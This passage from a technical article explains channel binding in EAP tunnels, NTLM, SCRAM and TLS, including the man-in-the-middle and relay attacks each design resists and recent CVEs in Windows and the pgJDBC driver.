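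Both forms need an inner login that produces a key. A one-time code, a plain password or a simple challenge-response login gives the client and the server no fresh secret, and everything they exchange passes through Mallory. A MAC computed from T alone would prove nothing, because Mallory has T. For these logins, Puthenkulam and colleagues instead recommend that operators issue separate credentials for use inside and outside tunnels, or allow the login only inside them. In 2010 Joe, a participant in a standards mailing list, wrote that tunnel methods typically don't try to bind plaintext password logins.

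If a login derives S from a password, whoever receives the first MAC may be able to test password guesses against it. Asokan and colleagues therefore want the client to send its MAC first. In their draft, Puthenkulam and colleagues have the server go first. They argue that mixing in T prevents guessing, which is true for an eavesdropper but not for Mallory, who has T. The exposure is limited, however, because the server sends its MAC only after the inner login has finished.

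An attacker can also claim that the software at its end of the tunnel is too old to support the binding. Under the draft, servers that require the binding turn such clients away, which also shuts out honest users who haven't upgraded.

### Attacks that the binding did not stop

Hoeper and Chen (2010) argued in *An inconvenient truth about tunneled authentications* that most tunnelled logins were still open to man-in-the-middle attacks despite cryptographic binding and other countermeasures. They named two widely used protocols, PEAP and the similar EAP-FAST, among those affected.

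*Extensible Authentication Protocol (EAP) Mutual Cryptographic Binding* (Hartman, Wasserman and Zhang, 2013) describes an attack on the client. Suppose Alice wants to reach a financial application, and Mallory has broken into the company's print server. Both services use the same authentication server to check Alice's login. Mallory intercepts Alice's connection and offers her a tunnel while posing as the application. When Alice logs in through it, Mallory takes the login out of the tunnel and forwards it to the authentication server as an ordinary login to the print server. The authentication server accepts it and sends S to the print server, as it would for any service a user logs in to. Mallory now has both T and S and can complete the binding, so Alice's computer mistakes the print server for the financial application.

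S is good evidence to the authentication server that Alice is at the other end of the tunnel, but poor evidence to Alice that the server is there, because the server gives S to other machines. Hartman and colleagues recommend binding with a second key that the login also produces and the server doesn't share. Alice's computer could also stop the attack by checking the tunnel's certificate, but they report that many clients make this check easy to switch off, and that others accept a certificate without checking the name in it.

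The assumption about T was also wrong, since *Triple handshakes* later showed that a third party can also have the master secret of a TLS connection.

### Relaying a Windows login

Windows has a similar weakness in NTLM, and on a much larger scale. DeMichillie (2026), in *NTLM to Be Disabled in Future Releases*, dates NTLM to Windows NT 3.1 in 1993. A newer protocol, Kerberos, has been the default since Windows 2000, but Windows still falls back on NTLM when Kerberos isn't available. Like the logins that EAP carries, NTLM runs inside other protocols, including those for file sharing, web access and company directories. It has three messages:

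1. Negotiate, client → server: the options that the client supports
2. Challenge, server → client: an 8-byte random number
3. Authenticate, client → server: the user's name and a response to the challenge

In NTLMv2, the current version, the response is a MAC on the challenge and other data, including the time and a nonce from the client, under a key derived from the user's password. In a company network, the server usually passes the response to a domain controller, which stores the users' keys and checks the response. The basic response proves that someone with the password answered this challenge, but it does not identify the connection on which the client sent it.

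Microsoft's *Mitigating NTLM Relay Attacks by Default* divides a relay into two steps. The attacker gets the victim's computer to log in to a machine the attacker controls, and then forwards the login to a real server. The first step can be easy, because Windows often logs in to file servers without asking the user, and an email or an Office document can contain a link to one. Suppose Alice's computer starts a login with Mallory's machine. Mallory starts a login with the company's mail server, passes the server's challenge to Alice's computer, and sends her computer's response back to the server. The mail server then treats Mallory as Alice. The two connections don't have to use the same protocol, so Mallory can use a login intended for a file server to get into Alice's mailbox.

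Microsoft reports that attackers have used such relays against Exchange, its mail server; Active Directory Certificate Services, which issues certificates within a company; and LDAP, the protocol programs use to read and change the company's directory of users and computers. Certificate services are a valuable target because an attacker may obtain a certificate in the victim's name that still works after the connection closes.

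One defence is to require a signature on every message after the login. The signing key comes from the login, and CrowdStrike's *From Domain User to SYSTEM* explains that the attacker never learns it, so the attacker can relay the login but can't send valid requests in the resulting session. This is implicit binding. When LDAP runs inside TLS, it has the same gap as PEAP, because the TLS keys then protect the traffic, and Mallory, who opened the TLS connection to the server, has those keys. In 2017 Microsoft fixed CVE-2017-8563, which allowed relays to LDAP servers that were configured to require signing. The fix added support for channel binding, according to Microsoft's summary, quoted in TrustedSec's *LDAP Channel Binding and LDAP Signing*.

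### Extended Protection for Authentication

Microsoft's name for channel binding in Windows logins is Extended Protection for Authentication. According to Microsoft's *KB5021989*, it ties a login to the outer TLS channel and to the name of the service that the client is trying to reach. In NTLMv2, both values go into the data that the response covers:

response = HMAC(key, challenge || ... || channel hash || service name || ...)

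The channel hash is usually an end-point binding, computed from the server's certificate, so the mail server rejects a response that Alice's computer made for Mallory's TLS server. If Alice's computer connects to Mallory's machine without TLS, the channel hash field contains only zeros, and the service name identifies a service on Mallory's machine. Mallory can't correct either field without the key.

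The service name works like the name that Lowe added to the Needham-Schroeder protocol, but it doesn't cover every case. If Mallory diverts a connection that Alice's computer was opening to the mail server, the service name is correct, and the server has to rely on the channel hash.

The binding can also fail in legitimate setups. Many companies place a load balancer in front of their servers, and if it terminates the TLS connection using a different certificate, the server detects the same mismatch as in an attack. Microsoft says that Extended Protection may not be trivial to enable everywhere, and that a significant part of the work of enabling it by default was dealing with setups that had been incompatible with it.

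### Fifteen years from option to default

Microsoft first released Extended Protection in 2009. Each application had to opt in to be protected, and the update didn't cover the older NTLMv1. The 2017 fix added support for LDAP. According to TrustedSec, a security consultancy, Microsoft planned to enforce channel binding for LDAP in 2020 and then postponed the change several times. Microsoft's March 2020 update added a setting for administrators and new log entries but did not change the default.

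The defaults began to change in February 2024, when an update to Exchange 2019 turned Extended Protection on for new and existing installations. Administrators of Exchange 2016 still had to run a script. Windows Server 2025, which came out that November, turned it on for certificate services and LDAP. However, the default there is "Enabled - When Supported", which lets clients without support for channel binding leave the value out. For LDAP, the stricter setting is "Always", and Microsoft's *Domain controller* page on the LDAP policy recommends it. The two settings treat a login over TLS as follows:

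| What the client sends | "When Supported" | "Always" |
|---|---|---|
| The correct channel value | Accepted | Accepted |
| A wrong channel value | Refused | Refused |
| No value, from a client that supports binding | Refused | Refused |
| No value, from a client that doesn't | Accepted | Refused |

As the last row shows, the default still lets Mallory relay Alice's login if her device doesn't support channel binding. Support is rare outside Windows, according to *LDAP Channel Binding and LDAP Signing Requirements* (LaPietra, 2019), a Microsoft engineer's post with updates up to November 2025. Many companies have printers, storage devices or Linux programs that log in to the directory, sometimes with powerful accounts.

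Still, "When Supported" is stronger than its name suggests, because an NTLMv2 response covers the data showing that the client supports channel binding. Mallory therefore can't remove that data from the response of an up-to-date Windows computer. In PEAP, by contrast, Mallory is the tunnel's client and can deny supporting the binding. "When Supported" is weak only for victims whose own software lacks the feature and for connections without TLS, which have no channel to bind and depend on signing instead.

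Sources disagree about whether Windows Server 2025 enables LDAP channel binding by default. TrustedSec writes that the release made no change and that channel binding is "completely disabled" unless an administrator configures it. Microsoft's announcement says that it is on by default, and LaPietra gives the setting as "When Supported". *LDAP signing*, a page of Microsoft's technical documentation, also says that it is on by default, but only for new deployments. An upgraded server keeps its old setting, which was "Never" in Windows Server 2019 and earlier, and this may explain the disagreement. Microsoft's account is more credible for new installations, but TrustedSec's description will fit many existing networks. TrustedSec's consultants also report that most of the company directories they assess enforce neither channel binding nor signing, and that many organizations haven't started to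 log which clients would fail.

Software flaws can defeat even strict settings. CrowdStrike describes a flaw from September 2025, CVE-2025-54918, that let an attacker with an ordinary user account take full control of a domain controller. The attacker altered the controller's own login in transit and relayed it back to the controller, a reflection like the one in the Selfie attack on TLS. This worked even where the controller required channel binding and LDAP signing. Microsoft has since released a fix.

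### Switching NTLM off

In the longer term, Microsoft plans to retire NTLM. It removed NTLMv1 from Windows 11 version 24H2 and Windows Server 2025, and no longer develops NTLMv2. In February 2026 DeMichillie reported that the next versions of Windows and Windows Server would disable NTLM by default, with the server version expected in 2027 or 2028. Administrators will be able to turn it back on, and those with old applications probably will.

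Kerberos makes relaying harder because the client obtains a ticket for a named service, and other services can't use it. But an attacker who gets the victim's computer to request a ticket for the target service may still be able to relay it. CrowdStrike lists Kerberos relay alongside NTLM relay. Channel binding will therefore remain useful after NTLM is gone, and Extended Protection covers Kerberos too.

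NTLMv1's cryptography also survives inside PEAP, because PEAP tunnels often carry MS-CHAPv2, a password method that uses it. Microsoft's *Manage NTLMv1 changes and prevent network authentication issues in Windows* (2025) explains that Windows can derive the credentials from the user's existing session, so an office computer can join the Wi-Fi without asking for a password. Since an update on October 13, 2026, recent versions of Windows block this automatic login by default on machines that don't run Credential Guard, a feature that protects stored credentials. Users can still type the password, and administrators can temporarily restore the old behaviour.

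## Password login with SCRAM over TLS: tls-unique, tls-server-end-point and tls-exporter

Microsoft added channel binding to NTLM late, but the Salted Challenge Response Authentication Mechanism (SCRAM) had it from the start. SCRAM is a password login in the SASL framework, meant for use inside TLS, and chat servers and databases use it. Newman, Menon-Sen and colleagues (2010), in *Salted Challenge Response Authentication Mechanism (SCRAM) SASL and GSS-API Mechanisms*, designed it because most internet applications sent the password itself through the TLS connection, which gives it to whoever is at the other end. SCRAM has no encryption of its own to fall back on, and the server must refuse the login if the binding fails.

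### A SCRAM login step by step

The server doesn't need to store Alice's password. It stores values that come from the password, a random salt and an iteration count i:

SaltedPassword = Hi(password, salt, i)

ClientKey = HMAC(SaltedPassword, "Client Key")

StoredKey = Hash(ClientKey)

ServerKey = HMAC(SaltedPassword, "Server Key")

Hi applies HMAC i times, which makes each guess at the password slower. Newman and colleagues recommend at least 4096 iterations when SCRAM uses SHA-1. The server keeps the salt, the iteration count, StoredKey and ServerKey. A client needs ClientKey to log in, and a thief who copies the server's database can't compute ClientKey from StoredKey without guessing the password.

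A login takes four messages. Nc and Ns are nonces from the client and the server, and this client uses the binding type tls-exporter:

1. Client → server: p=tls-exporter,n=alice,r=Nc
2. Server → client: r=NcNs,s=salt,i=4096
3. Client → server: c=B,r=NcNs,p=proof
4. Server → client: v=signature

The first message opens with a header, "p=tls-exporter,", which names the binding type. In the third message, B is the same header followed by the binding value, both in a text encoding called base64. The client then joins the first three messages into one string, leaving out the opening header and the proof, and computes the proof from it:

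AuthMessage = n=alice,r=Nc,r=NcNs,s=salt,i=4096,c=B,r=NcNs

ClientSignature = HMAC(StoredKey, AuthMessage)

proof = ClientKey XOR ClientSignature

XOR compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ, so applying the same string twice restores the original. In a four-bit example, if ClientKey is 1010 and ClientSignature is 0110, the proof is 1100. The server computes the same ClientSignature from its StoredKey and recovers ClientKey as 1100 XOR 0110 = 1010. It then hashes ClientKey and compares the hash with StoredKey. If they match, the client knows the password. The client then checks the server's signature in message 4, which is HMAC(ServerKey, AuthMessage).

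Suppose Mallory sits between Alice and the server, with a separate TLS connection to each. Alice's client puts the channel-binding value for its own connection into B. If Mallory forwards B unchanged, it doesn't match the server's connection. If Mallory substitutes the value the server expects, the server computes a different ClientSignature, say 0011. The server then recovers 1100 XOR 0011 = 1111, which is not ClientKey, and the login fails.

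Checking the proof alone would not catch the unchanged B, because the proof is correct for the message Alice sent. Newman and colleagues therefore require the server to construct B from its own side of the connection and compare it with the B it received.

Without channel binding, Alice's client would not notice Mallory either. The server's signature shows that someone with ServerKey took part in the login, but SCRAM does not identify the server by name, and Mallory can forward the signature.

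Channel binding doesn't protect a weak password from Mallory. Alice's client sends its proof before the server can detect the mismatch, so Mallory can test guesses against that proof offline and may find the password even though the login fails.

### How the opening flag exposes a downgrade

Some clients and servers don't support channel binding, so the two sides have to negotiate it. A server that supports it offers each SCRAM method under two names, such as SCRAM-SHA-256 and SCRAM-SHA-256-PLUS, where "PLUS" means with binding. The client's header then starts with one of three flags:

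| Flag | What it means | What a server that supports binding does |
|---|---|---|
| p, with a binding type | The client requires this type of binding | Checks the value, or refuses if it doesn't support the type |
| y | The client supports binding but thinks the server doesn't | Refuses |
| n | The client doesn't support binding | Continues, unless its policy requires binding |

The client receives the list of methods before the login starts, when only TLS protects it, so Mallory, who controls both TLS connections, can delete the PLUS names. Alice's client then concludes that the server doesn't support channel binding and opens with the flag y. Because the server did offer binding, a y means that somebody has changed the list, and the server must refuse the login.

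If Mallory changes the y to an n in the first message, the server expects B to contain biws, the base64 encoding of "n,,". But the client repeats its original header in B, so the server receives eSws, the encoding of "y,,". If Mallory changes B as well, the proof no longer verifies.

An honest n leaves the same gap as the Windows setting "When Supported". A server can close it by offering only the PLUS names.

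Mallory can also avoid SCRAM by offering the client only PLAIN, a SASL method that sends the password itself. If the client agrees, Mallory gets the password and can use it to log in to the real server. XMPP is an open chat protocol, and the XMPP Standards Foundation's *TLS Channel-Binding Downgrade Protection* leaves PLAIN out for this reason. If the client and server both support PLAIN, their security depends on TLS alone.

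### The three binding values

SCRAM leaves the choice of channel-binding value to other standards. *Channel Bindings for TLS* (RFC 5929; Altman, Williams and Zhu, 2010) defines tls-unique and tls-server-end-point for general use.

The value of tls-unique is the first Finished message of the most recent handshake on the connection. In TLS 1.2 and earlier, the client sends this message in a full handshake, and the server sends it when a session is resumed. These versions also allow a new handshake on an open connection, which changes the value. If that happens during a login, the client and server may use different values and a legitimate login fails, so servers must not request a new handshake at that point. The original 2008 definition always used the client's Finished message from the first handshake. The first implementations worked differently, and Altman and colleagues changed the definition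 to match them.

SCRAM made tls-unique its default channel binding. tls-unique has since fallen out of favour because an attacker could give two connections the same binding value, and TLS 1.3 doesn't define it.

The value of tls-server-end-point is a hash of the server's certificate, byte for byte as the server sent it. The hash function is the one used in the certificate's signature algorithm, except that SHA-256 replaces the weak functions MD5 and SHA-1. If the signature algorithm uses no hash function, or more than one, the value is undefined. This binding type isn't available on connections without a server certificate, such as those that use a pre-shared key.

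This end-point binding is easy to use behind a proxy. At many sites, one machine handles TLS and passes the decrypted traffic to another that checks passwords. The second machine needs only a copy of the certificate to compute the binding value. With a unique binding, the first machine would have to pass on a fresh value for every connection, which may require new software. Altman and colleagues recommended tls-unique except, perhaps, where such proxies are common.

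Whited (2022), in *Channel Bindings for TLS 1.3*, also known as RFC 9266, added tls-exporter. It uses the exporter, the TLS function that derives fresh values for applications. In Rescorla's standard, the exporter builds on the same keyed function F and the same Main Secret as the rest of the TLS 1.3 key schedule:

exporter secret = F(Main Secret, "exp master", Hash(ClientHello || ... || server's Finished))

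exporter(label, context, length) = F(F(exporter secret, label, Hash("")), "exporter", Hash(context), length)

Here "" is an empty string, and the outer F returns the number of bytes the length specifies. For tls-exporter, the label is "EXPORTER-Channel-Binding", the context is empty and the length is 32 bytes. The label keeps the value separate from anything else an application exports from the same connection. Whited warns against using the value as a secret key, because login methods may reveal it.

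The exporter secret covers both nonces, both Diffie-Hellman numbers, the negotiated options, and the server's certificate, signature and Finished message. Like the application keys, it leaves out the client's Certificate, CertificateVerify and Finished messages. It also leaves out any certificate the client sends after the handshake at the server's request.

This omission does not help someone relaying a login, since the two connections still have different values. It matters when an application needs evidence of both the password and a client certificate. If one machine handles TLS and passes only the 32 bytes to a login server, the login server can check that Alice's password proof belongs to that connection, but the value would be the same whether the client had presented Alice's certificate, somebody else's or none. On a strict reading, tls-exporter therefore does not meet RFC 5056, which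 requires a unique binding to cover any authentication that helped set up the channel. In a full TLS 1.2 handshake, tls-unique did cover the client's certificate, because the client's Finished comes after it. Most SCRAM clients identify themselves only by password, so the omission does not affect them.

RFC 9266 makes tls-exporter the default for SCRAM over TLS 1.3. Applications can also use it over TLS 1.2, but only if the connection disallows renegotiation and uses an extension that makes its master secret unique.

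### One login per connection

A tls-exporter value identifies one TLS connection, which is all that RFC 5056 requires of a unique binding. It does not provide the stronger uniqueness that Whited describes, in which the value would also identify the particular login. Two logins over the same connection therefore get the same 32 bytes.

Suppose a program keeps one connection open to a server and logs in first as Alice and then as Bob. The binding value can't show which login a message belongs to. An attacker might be able to splice contexts within this single channel by replaying a message from the first login in the second or, if the logins use different methods, by carrying a message from one method into the other.

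SCRAM itself protects against replay, because each proof covers fresh nonces from both sides. But RFC 9266 is meant for any login method, including future ones, and Whited writes that formal analysis is "essentially impossible" without a general guarantee. The standard therefore forbids applications from using the value for more than one login on a connection, and requires them to close the connection as soon as the protocol running over it has finished. An exporter could provide the stronger property if its context were a name or number for each login, but RFC 9266 leaves the context empty.

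Whited considers multiple logins on one connection rare. The rule is most likely to matter in software that reuses connections to save time, and TLS doesn't enforce it.

### The jabber.ru interception

In October 2023 an administrator of jabber.ru, a Russian chat service started in 2000, got a message that the server's certificate had expired, but all the certificates on the server were valid. The investigation, described in *Encrypted traffic interception on Hetzner and Linode targeting the largest Russian XMPP* (ValdikSS, 2023), found that the expired certificate had never been on the server and belonged to a different private key. Someone had placed a machine between the internet and jabber.ru's servers at two hosting companies in Germany, Hetzner and Linode. The machine decrypted all traffic on the main port for chat clients and re-encrypted it before passing it on.

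The attacker had obtained genuine certificates for the service's domain names from Let's Encrypt, a free certificate authority. Snikket's *On the jabber.ru MITM attack* (2023) explains that this isn't hard for anyone who can intercept a server's traffic. Let's Encrypt tests whether an applicant controls a domain by contacting the domain's server, and the intercepting machine could answer in its place. Clients that checked the certificate found no problem until the attacker failed to renew it in time.

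ValdikSS confirmed the interception from 21 July to 19 October 2023 and thought it might have begun in April. During that time the attacker could act as any user who connected, reading messages stored on the server and sending new ones, without knowing the user's password. ValdikSS believes that German police ordered the hosting companies to set up the interception, which would explain why it happened at both, but the report contains no direct evidence of this.

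jabber.ru had not turned on channel binding. If it had, a client using SCRAM with binding would have computed its value from its connection to the intercepting machine, and the server would have refused the login. This would have protected only users whose software supported binding and refused to send a plain password. The operators could also have noticed the rogue certificates sooner by watching the public logs in which certificate authorities record what they issue.

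### Is end-point binding enough?

PostgreSQL, an open-source database, supports SCRAM with tls-server-end-point but not with tls-exporter. In *RFC 9266*, a November thread on the PostgreSQL developers' mailing list, Neustradamus (2025) asked the project to add tls-exporter and cited the jabber.ru interception as a reason. Heikki Linnakangas, one of the developers, welcomed the idea but thought PostgreSQL's existing binding would already stop such an attack if correctly configured.

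Jacob Champion disagreed at first, arguing that a unique binding works even if the attacker has the server's private key, whereas an end-point binding doesn't. Linnakangas replied that the jabber.ru attacker had apparently used a new key with a new certificate. The new certificate's hash would have differed from the real one's, so the end-point binding would have failed as intended. Champion accepted this. Williams, who wrote RFC 5056 and co-wrote RFC 5929, also confirmed that tls-server-end-point was sufficient.

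They then discussed what happens if an attacker steals the server's key. The attacker can present the server's own certificate to Alice, so the tls-server-end-point value will be the same on both of the attacker's connections, but the tls-exporter values will still differ. Williams doubted that this helped much, since someone who could steal the key could presumably steal the server's login data too. Champion answered that modern deployments often store the two separately, so they can leak in different ways. Williams agreed that this was true of a leak like Heartbleed, a 2014 bug that let outsiders read parts of a TLS server's memory, but still considered the loss of the key "close enough to catastrophic". Champion thought it was worth making the loss slightly less catastrophic, and Williams called that a fair view.

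The following table compares the two bindings for a client and server that both insist on using one:

| What the attacker in the middle has | tls-server-end-point | tls-exporter |
|---|---|---|
| A valid certificate for the domain with a new key, as at jabber.ru | Login fails | Login fails |
| The server's own certificate and private key | Attack succeeds | Login fails |
| The same, plus the user's StoredKey and ServerKey | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds |

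In the last case, the attacker can complete Alice's login without the real server. The attacker then XORs Alice's proof with HMAC(StoredKey, AuthMessage) to get her ClientKey, and can use it to log in to the real server as Alice over a separate connection, with the correct binding value for that connection.

The jabber.ru case is therefore a good argument for turning on channel binding, but not for preferring one type over the other. It may even favour Williams's first answer. If a hosting company helped the attacker, it could perhaps have copied a server's disk, which may well have held both the private key and the login data. Champion's argument is stronger for a database whose TLS connections end on another machine, because a leak from that machine might expose the key but no login data.

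By the end, Champion and Williams both thought a unique binding would be better for most PostgreSQL users. Williams still wanted to keep some form of end-point binding for websites behind proxies. But Neustradamus reported that Simon Josefsson, who maintains the GNU SASL library, wanted to drop the existing end-point binding.

### Choosing between two types

Adding a second channel-binding type means the client and server must agree on which to use. SCRAM protects the client's choice, but not the information that led to it. Newman and colleagues deliberately left this out of their standard.

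The XMPP Standards Foundation's 2026 specification describes how an attacker can exploit it in chat software, where servers announce the types they support:

1. Mallory connects to Alice's client with TLS 1.3 and to the server with TLS 1.2.
2. The server offers tls-unique and tls-server-end-point, the types it supports over TLS 1.2.
3. Alice's client can't use tls-unique over TLS 1.3, so it chooses tls-server-end-point.

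If Mallory has the server's private key, this restores the attack that tls-exporter would have prevented. To counter it, the specification has the server add its TLS version to its first SCRAM message, as "t=0303" for TLS 1.2 or "t=0304" for TLS 1.3. Alice's client compares that with the version of its own connection and stops if they differ. Mallory can't change the number without being detected, because the proof covers AuthMessage, which includes the server's first message.

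This specification builds on the XMPP Standards Foundation's *SASL SCRAM Downgrade Protection* (2025), which protects the lists of login methods and binding types. Both specifications are still experimental. Champion gave that status as a reason not to use the 2025 specification in PostgreSQL, and preferred to wait for a published internet standard on negotiation. Two others in the thread, Daniel Gustafsson and Williams, agreed.

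### Certificates that name no hash

End-point binding also has a gap in its definition. RFC 5929 takes the hash function from the certificate's signature algorithm, which works for a certificate signed with, say, "RSA with SHA-256". Newer signature algorithms such as Ed25519, Ed448 and ML-DSA (which is designed to withstand quantum computers) do any hashing internally and don't name a separate hash function. As a result, tls-server-end-point has no defined value for certificates signed with them. Williams, who co-wrote RFC 5929, told the PostgreSQL developers that he shared the blame for this gap.

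Altman and colleagues foresaw the case in 2010 but left it to a later update, if it ever arose. In October 2025, Panos Kampanakis of Amazon suggested an erratum, a published correction, stating that RFC 5929's ordinary rule applies to algorithms with a built-in hash. In a reply on the TLS mailing list, *Re*, Williams (2025) thought that the standard needed a proper update and asked who would do the work. In July 2026, IANA's registry still listed RFC 5929 as the type's only specification and 2010 as the date of its last change.

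Until there is an agreed rule, developers have to choose how their programs handle this. If a client and a server use different hash functions, legitimate logins fail. A client that skips the binding can log in but loses the protection. Whoever issues the certificate chooses the algorithm, and during an attack that may be the attacker.

### A driver that did not insist on binding

In July 2026 the PostgreSQL project reported a flaw of this kind, CVE-2026-54291, in pgJDBC, the driver that Java programs use to connect to the database. The driver has a setting, channelBinding=require, for users who want a connection to fail if it can't be bound. According to the project's notice, from PostgreSQL (2026), an attacker who could intercept the TLS connection could make the driver log in without binding, even with this setting:

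1. The driver connects, and Mallory presents a certificate signed with Ed25519.
2. The driver's SCRAM library can't find a hash function for the certificate. It returns an empty binding value instead of reporting an error.
3. The driver checks that the server has offered SCRAM-SHA-256-PLUS, which it has.
4. The login goes ahead with plain SCRAM-SHA-256, and the user gets no warning.

The driver fell back to a login with no binding, which Mallory could relay, rather than sending the empty value to the server as a binding. The opening flag should prevent this fallback when both sides support binding, but a server that follows the standard refuses only y. A relay to such a server could therefore succeed only if the driver opened with n, the flag for a client that doesn't support binding.

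The library's flaw has its own entry in the US government's vulnerability database, NVD's *CVE-2026-53712 Detail*. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54291* (2026) points out that the driver would have accepted an unbound login even with a corrected library, because it never checked which login method the two sides had actually used. According to SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-54291*, the repaired driver now stops if the binding value is empty or if the name of the chosen method doesn't end in "-PLUS".

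The flaw affected versions 42.7.4 to 42.7.11, and version 42.7.12 fixes it. Only users who had chosen "require" lost a promised protection. The default setting, "prefer", is documented to fall back to plain SCRAM, so most users never had a guarantee against a relay. Strict certificate checking would still have stopped an attacker who couldn't get a certificate that the driver trusted, but people choose "require" partly in case an attacker has one, as happened at jabber.ru.

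The same setting had already failed in June 2025. GitLab's *CVE-2025-49146* (2025) describes how the driver, even when configured to require channel binding, still accepted login methods that don't support it, including a plain password.

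## Attacks that give two connections the same binding value

A client and a server that always insist on channel binding can still be fooled if an attacker makes the binding values of two different connections equal. The server compares the value covered by the client's proof with its own copy, and the two match. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues call this channel synchronization. In their definition, two parties run a sequence of protocols, such as TLS followed by SCRAM. The attack succeeds if both finish with the same binding value and each has used an uncompromised credential somewhere in the sequence, but they disagree about some parameter, such as which certificate the TLS server presented.

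The attack breaks compound authentication. Suppose Bob completes a series of protocol runs, and in at least one of them the other party used an uncompromised credential and the session secrets didn't leak. Compound authentication then guarantees that the same party took part in all the runs, and that Bob and that party agree on the parameters and keys of each. In TLS followed by SCRAM, Alice is anonymous during the TLS handshake and only her password identifies her. The server must therefore be able to confirm from the password authentication that she is also at the other end of the TLS connection, even if the server's TLS key has been stolen.

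### One master secret on two connections

TLS 1.2 and earlier versions derive a connection's keys from a master secret:

master secret = PRF(pre-master secret, "master secret", client nonce || server nonce)

PRF is a keyed function like the F in TLS 1.3. In the RSA key exchange, the client picks a random pre-master secret and encrypts it with the server's public key. Bhargavan, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, in *Triple Handshakes and Cookie Cutters*, showed in 2014 how a malicious server can end up with one master secret on two connections. Alice connects to Mallory's server, and Mallory connects to Bob's:

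1. Alice sends her nonce, and Mallory forwards it to Bob.
2. Bob replies with his nonce and a session ID, and Mallory forwards both to Alice.
3. Bob sends his certificate. Mallory sends Alice a different one, issued to Mallory.
4. Alice encrypts a pre-master secret with Mallory's public key. Mallory decrypts it, re-encrypts it with Bob's public key and sends it to him.
5. Mallory computes a separate Finished message for each connection, and both handshakes succeed.

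This is Lowe's attack on the Needham-Schroeder protocol with a pre-master secret in place of a nonce. Alice and Bob now hold the same keys, and each thinks only Mallory shares them. No one has impersonated anyone yet, because Alice knows she is connected to the owner of Mallory's certificate and Bob knows only that his client is anonymous.

Diffie-Hellman has the same problem, which is more surprising because both parties contribute to the result. But TLS 1.2 lets the server choose the prime and the base. Suppose Bob offers the prime 23 and the base 5, and sends 5^15 mod 23 = 19. Mallory passes the 19 on to Alice but replaces the prime with 19 × 18 = 342. Since 19^2 mod 342 = 19, every higher power of 19 also gives 19, and Alice gets 19 whatever her secret is. Mallory then sends Bob 5 as the client's half of the exchange, and Bob also computes 5^15 mod 23 = 19.

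The number 342 isn't prime, so Alice's software could detect the trick. But none of the mainstream TLS libraries ran a full primality test, because their developers thought it required too much computation.

### One tls-unique value after resumption

The tls-unique values of the two connections still differ at this point, because the Finished messages they come from cover different certificates.

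The difference disappears if Alice reconnects to Mallory and resumes the session. In TLS 1.2, a resumption handshake contains new nonces, the session ID and the two Finished messages, but no certificates and no key exchange. Mallory resumes the session with Bob at the same time and forwards every message unchanged. Both Finished messages verify because each is a MAC over the handshake transcript under the master secret, and the two connections have the same transcript and master secret. They now also have the same tls-unique value.

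If Alice then logs in with SCRAM, Mallory forwards her messages to Bob. Both connections have the same binding value, so Bob's server accepts Mallory as Alice. The name "triple handshake" comes from a variant with a third handshake, in which Alice identifies herself with a client certificate and Mallory again forwards everything.

The shared master secret also defeats the binding in PEAP. When a device moves to another wireless access point, PEAP can resume the TLS session and skip the inner login. PEAP then uses zeros in place of the inner login's key, so the compound key depends only on the tunnel's key material, which Mallory has. After relaying one login by Alice, Mallory can join the network as Alice without contacting her device again.

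All of this requires Alice to be willing to log in at Mallory's server with a credential that Bob also accepts. Bhargavan and colleagues concede that this is more plausible for certificates than for passwords, which people are supposed to use at only one server. Still, channel binding exists to protect users who connect to the wrong server.

Published proofs of TLS security had not ruled the attack out. Most ignored both resumption and renegotiation, the feature that allows a new handshake on an open connection. One covered only resumption and another only renegotiation. A proof that covered both relied on the application to handle changes between handshakes correctly.

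Several browser makers responded by refusing to let a server change its certificate during renegotiation. That stops the client-certificate variant but not the attacks on SCRAM and PEAP. The people who defined tls-unique acknowledged that applications should not use it after resumption.

### Diffie-Hellman values from small subgroups

Some protocols, such as IKEv2, the current version of IPsec's key exchange, only allow groups from a fixed list, so Mallory can't substitute a false prime. But some of those groups contain numbers whose powers take only a few different values. For instance, the powers of 2 modulo 31 are 2, 4, 8, 16 and 1, and then they repeat. These numbers form a subgroup of size 5.

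Suppose Alice and Bob use the prime 31 and the base 3. Alice's secret is 7, so she sends 3^7 mod 31 = 17. Bob's secret is 22, so he sends 3^22 mod 31 = 14. Mallory, in the middle, sends each of them a 2 instead. Alice computes 2^7 mod 31 = 4, and Bob computes 2^22 mod 31 = 4. The powers of 2 mod 31 form a subgroup of size 5, so the two results match with probability 1/5. For a subgroup of size k, the probability is 1/k, and Mallory can find each result by trying all k possibilities.

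Mallory forwards the nonces unchanged, so equal results lead to equal session keys. An earlier proposal for IKEv2 derived a binding value from the session key and the two nonces, and Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues showed that this attack defeats it. IKEv2 requires implementations to reject 0, 1 and p − 1, but they must check for other small subgroups only if they reuse their secrets. Groups 22 to 24 on IKEv2's list have many such subgroups, and several open-source programs skipped the check.

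Curve25519 is a fast and widely used form of Diffie-Hellman that uses points on an elliptic curve instead of numbers. It treats every 32-byte string as a valid public key, although 12 points fall in small subgroups, the largest of size 8. Its documentation described rejecting these points as "unnecessary for Diffie-Hellman". That is reasonable if the only aim is to keep two honest parties' key secret, since neither would send such a point. But Mallory can send one to both sides, and the two sides will then compute the same key with probability at least 1/8.

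Even a group with only the trivial subgroups can fail if the software doesn't check the values it receives. In SRP, a password-based key exchange, the server stores a number computed from the password. Mallory can register an account with Bob for which the stored number is 1, then send values that make the session key 1 on the connections to both Bob and Alice. OpenSSL's implementation did not prevent this.

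### SSH binds only to the first exchange

SSH, the standard protocol for logging in to remote computers, has a different weakness. It recommends a new key exchange every hour or after every gigabyte of data. Each exchange produces a Diffie-Hellman secret K and a hash H of that exchange. The hash of the first exchange also serves as the session ID for the rest of the connection:

session key = KDF(K, H, session ID)

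KDF is a function that turns its inputs into keys. Since the session ID never changes, every later exchange is bound to the first one but not to those in between. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues describe an attack that needs three exchanges:

1. Alice connects to Bob's server and logs in. Mallory obtains the session key and the session ID, perhaps through a software bug.
2. When Alice's client starts the second exchange, Mallory intercepts it and answers with Mallory's own server key. SSH allows a server to change its key at this point. Alice and Bob now have different session keys.
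3. When Alice's client starts the third exchange, Mallory relays it between Alice and Bob.

After the third exchange, Alice and Bob again agree on their keys and still have the same session ID. They cannot tell from that exchange that their second exchanges were different. The attack requires a stolen session key, so it is much harder to carry out than the one on TLS, but changing keys regularly is supposed to limit the damage from such a theft. TLS renegotiation avoids this problem by binding each handshake on a connection to the one before it.

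### Contributive values and the repairs

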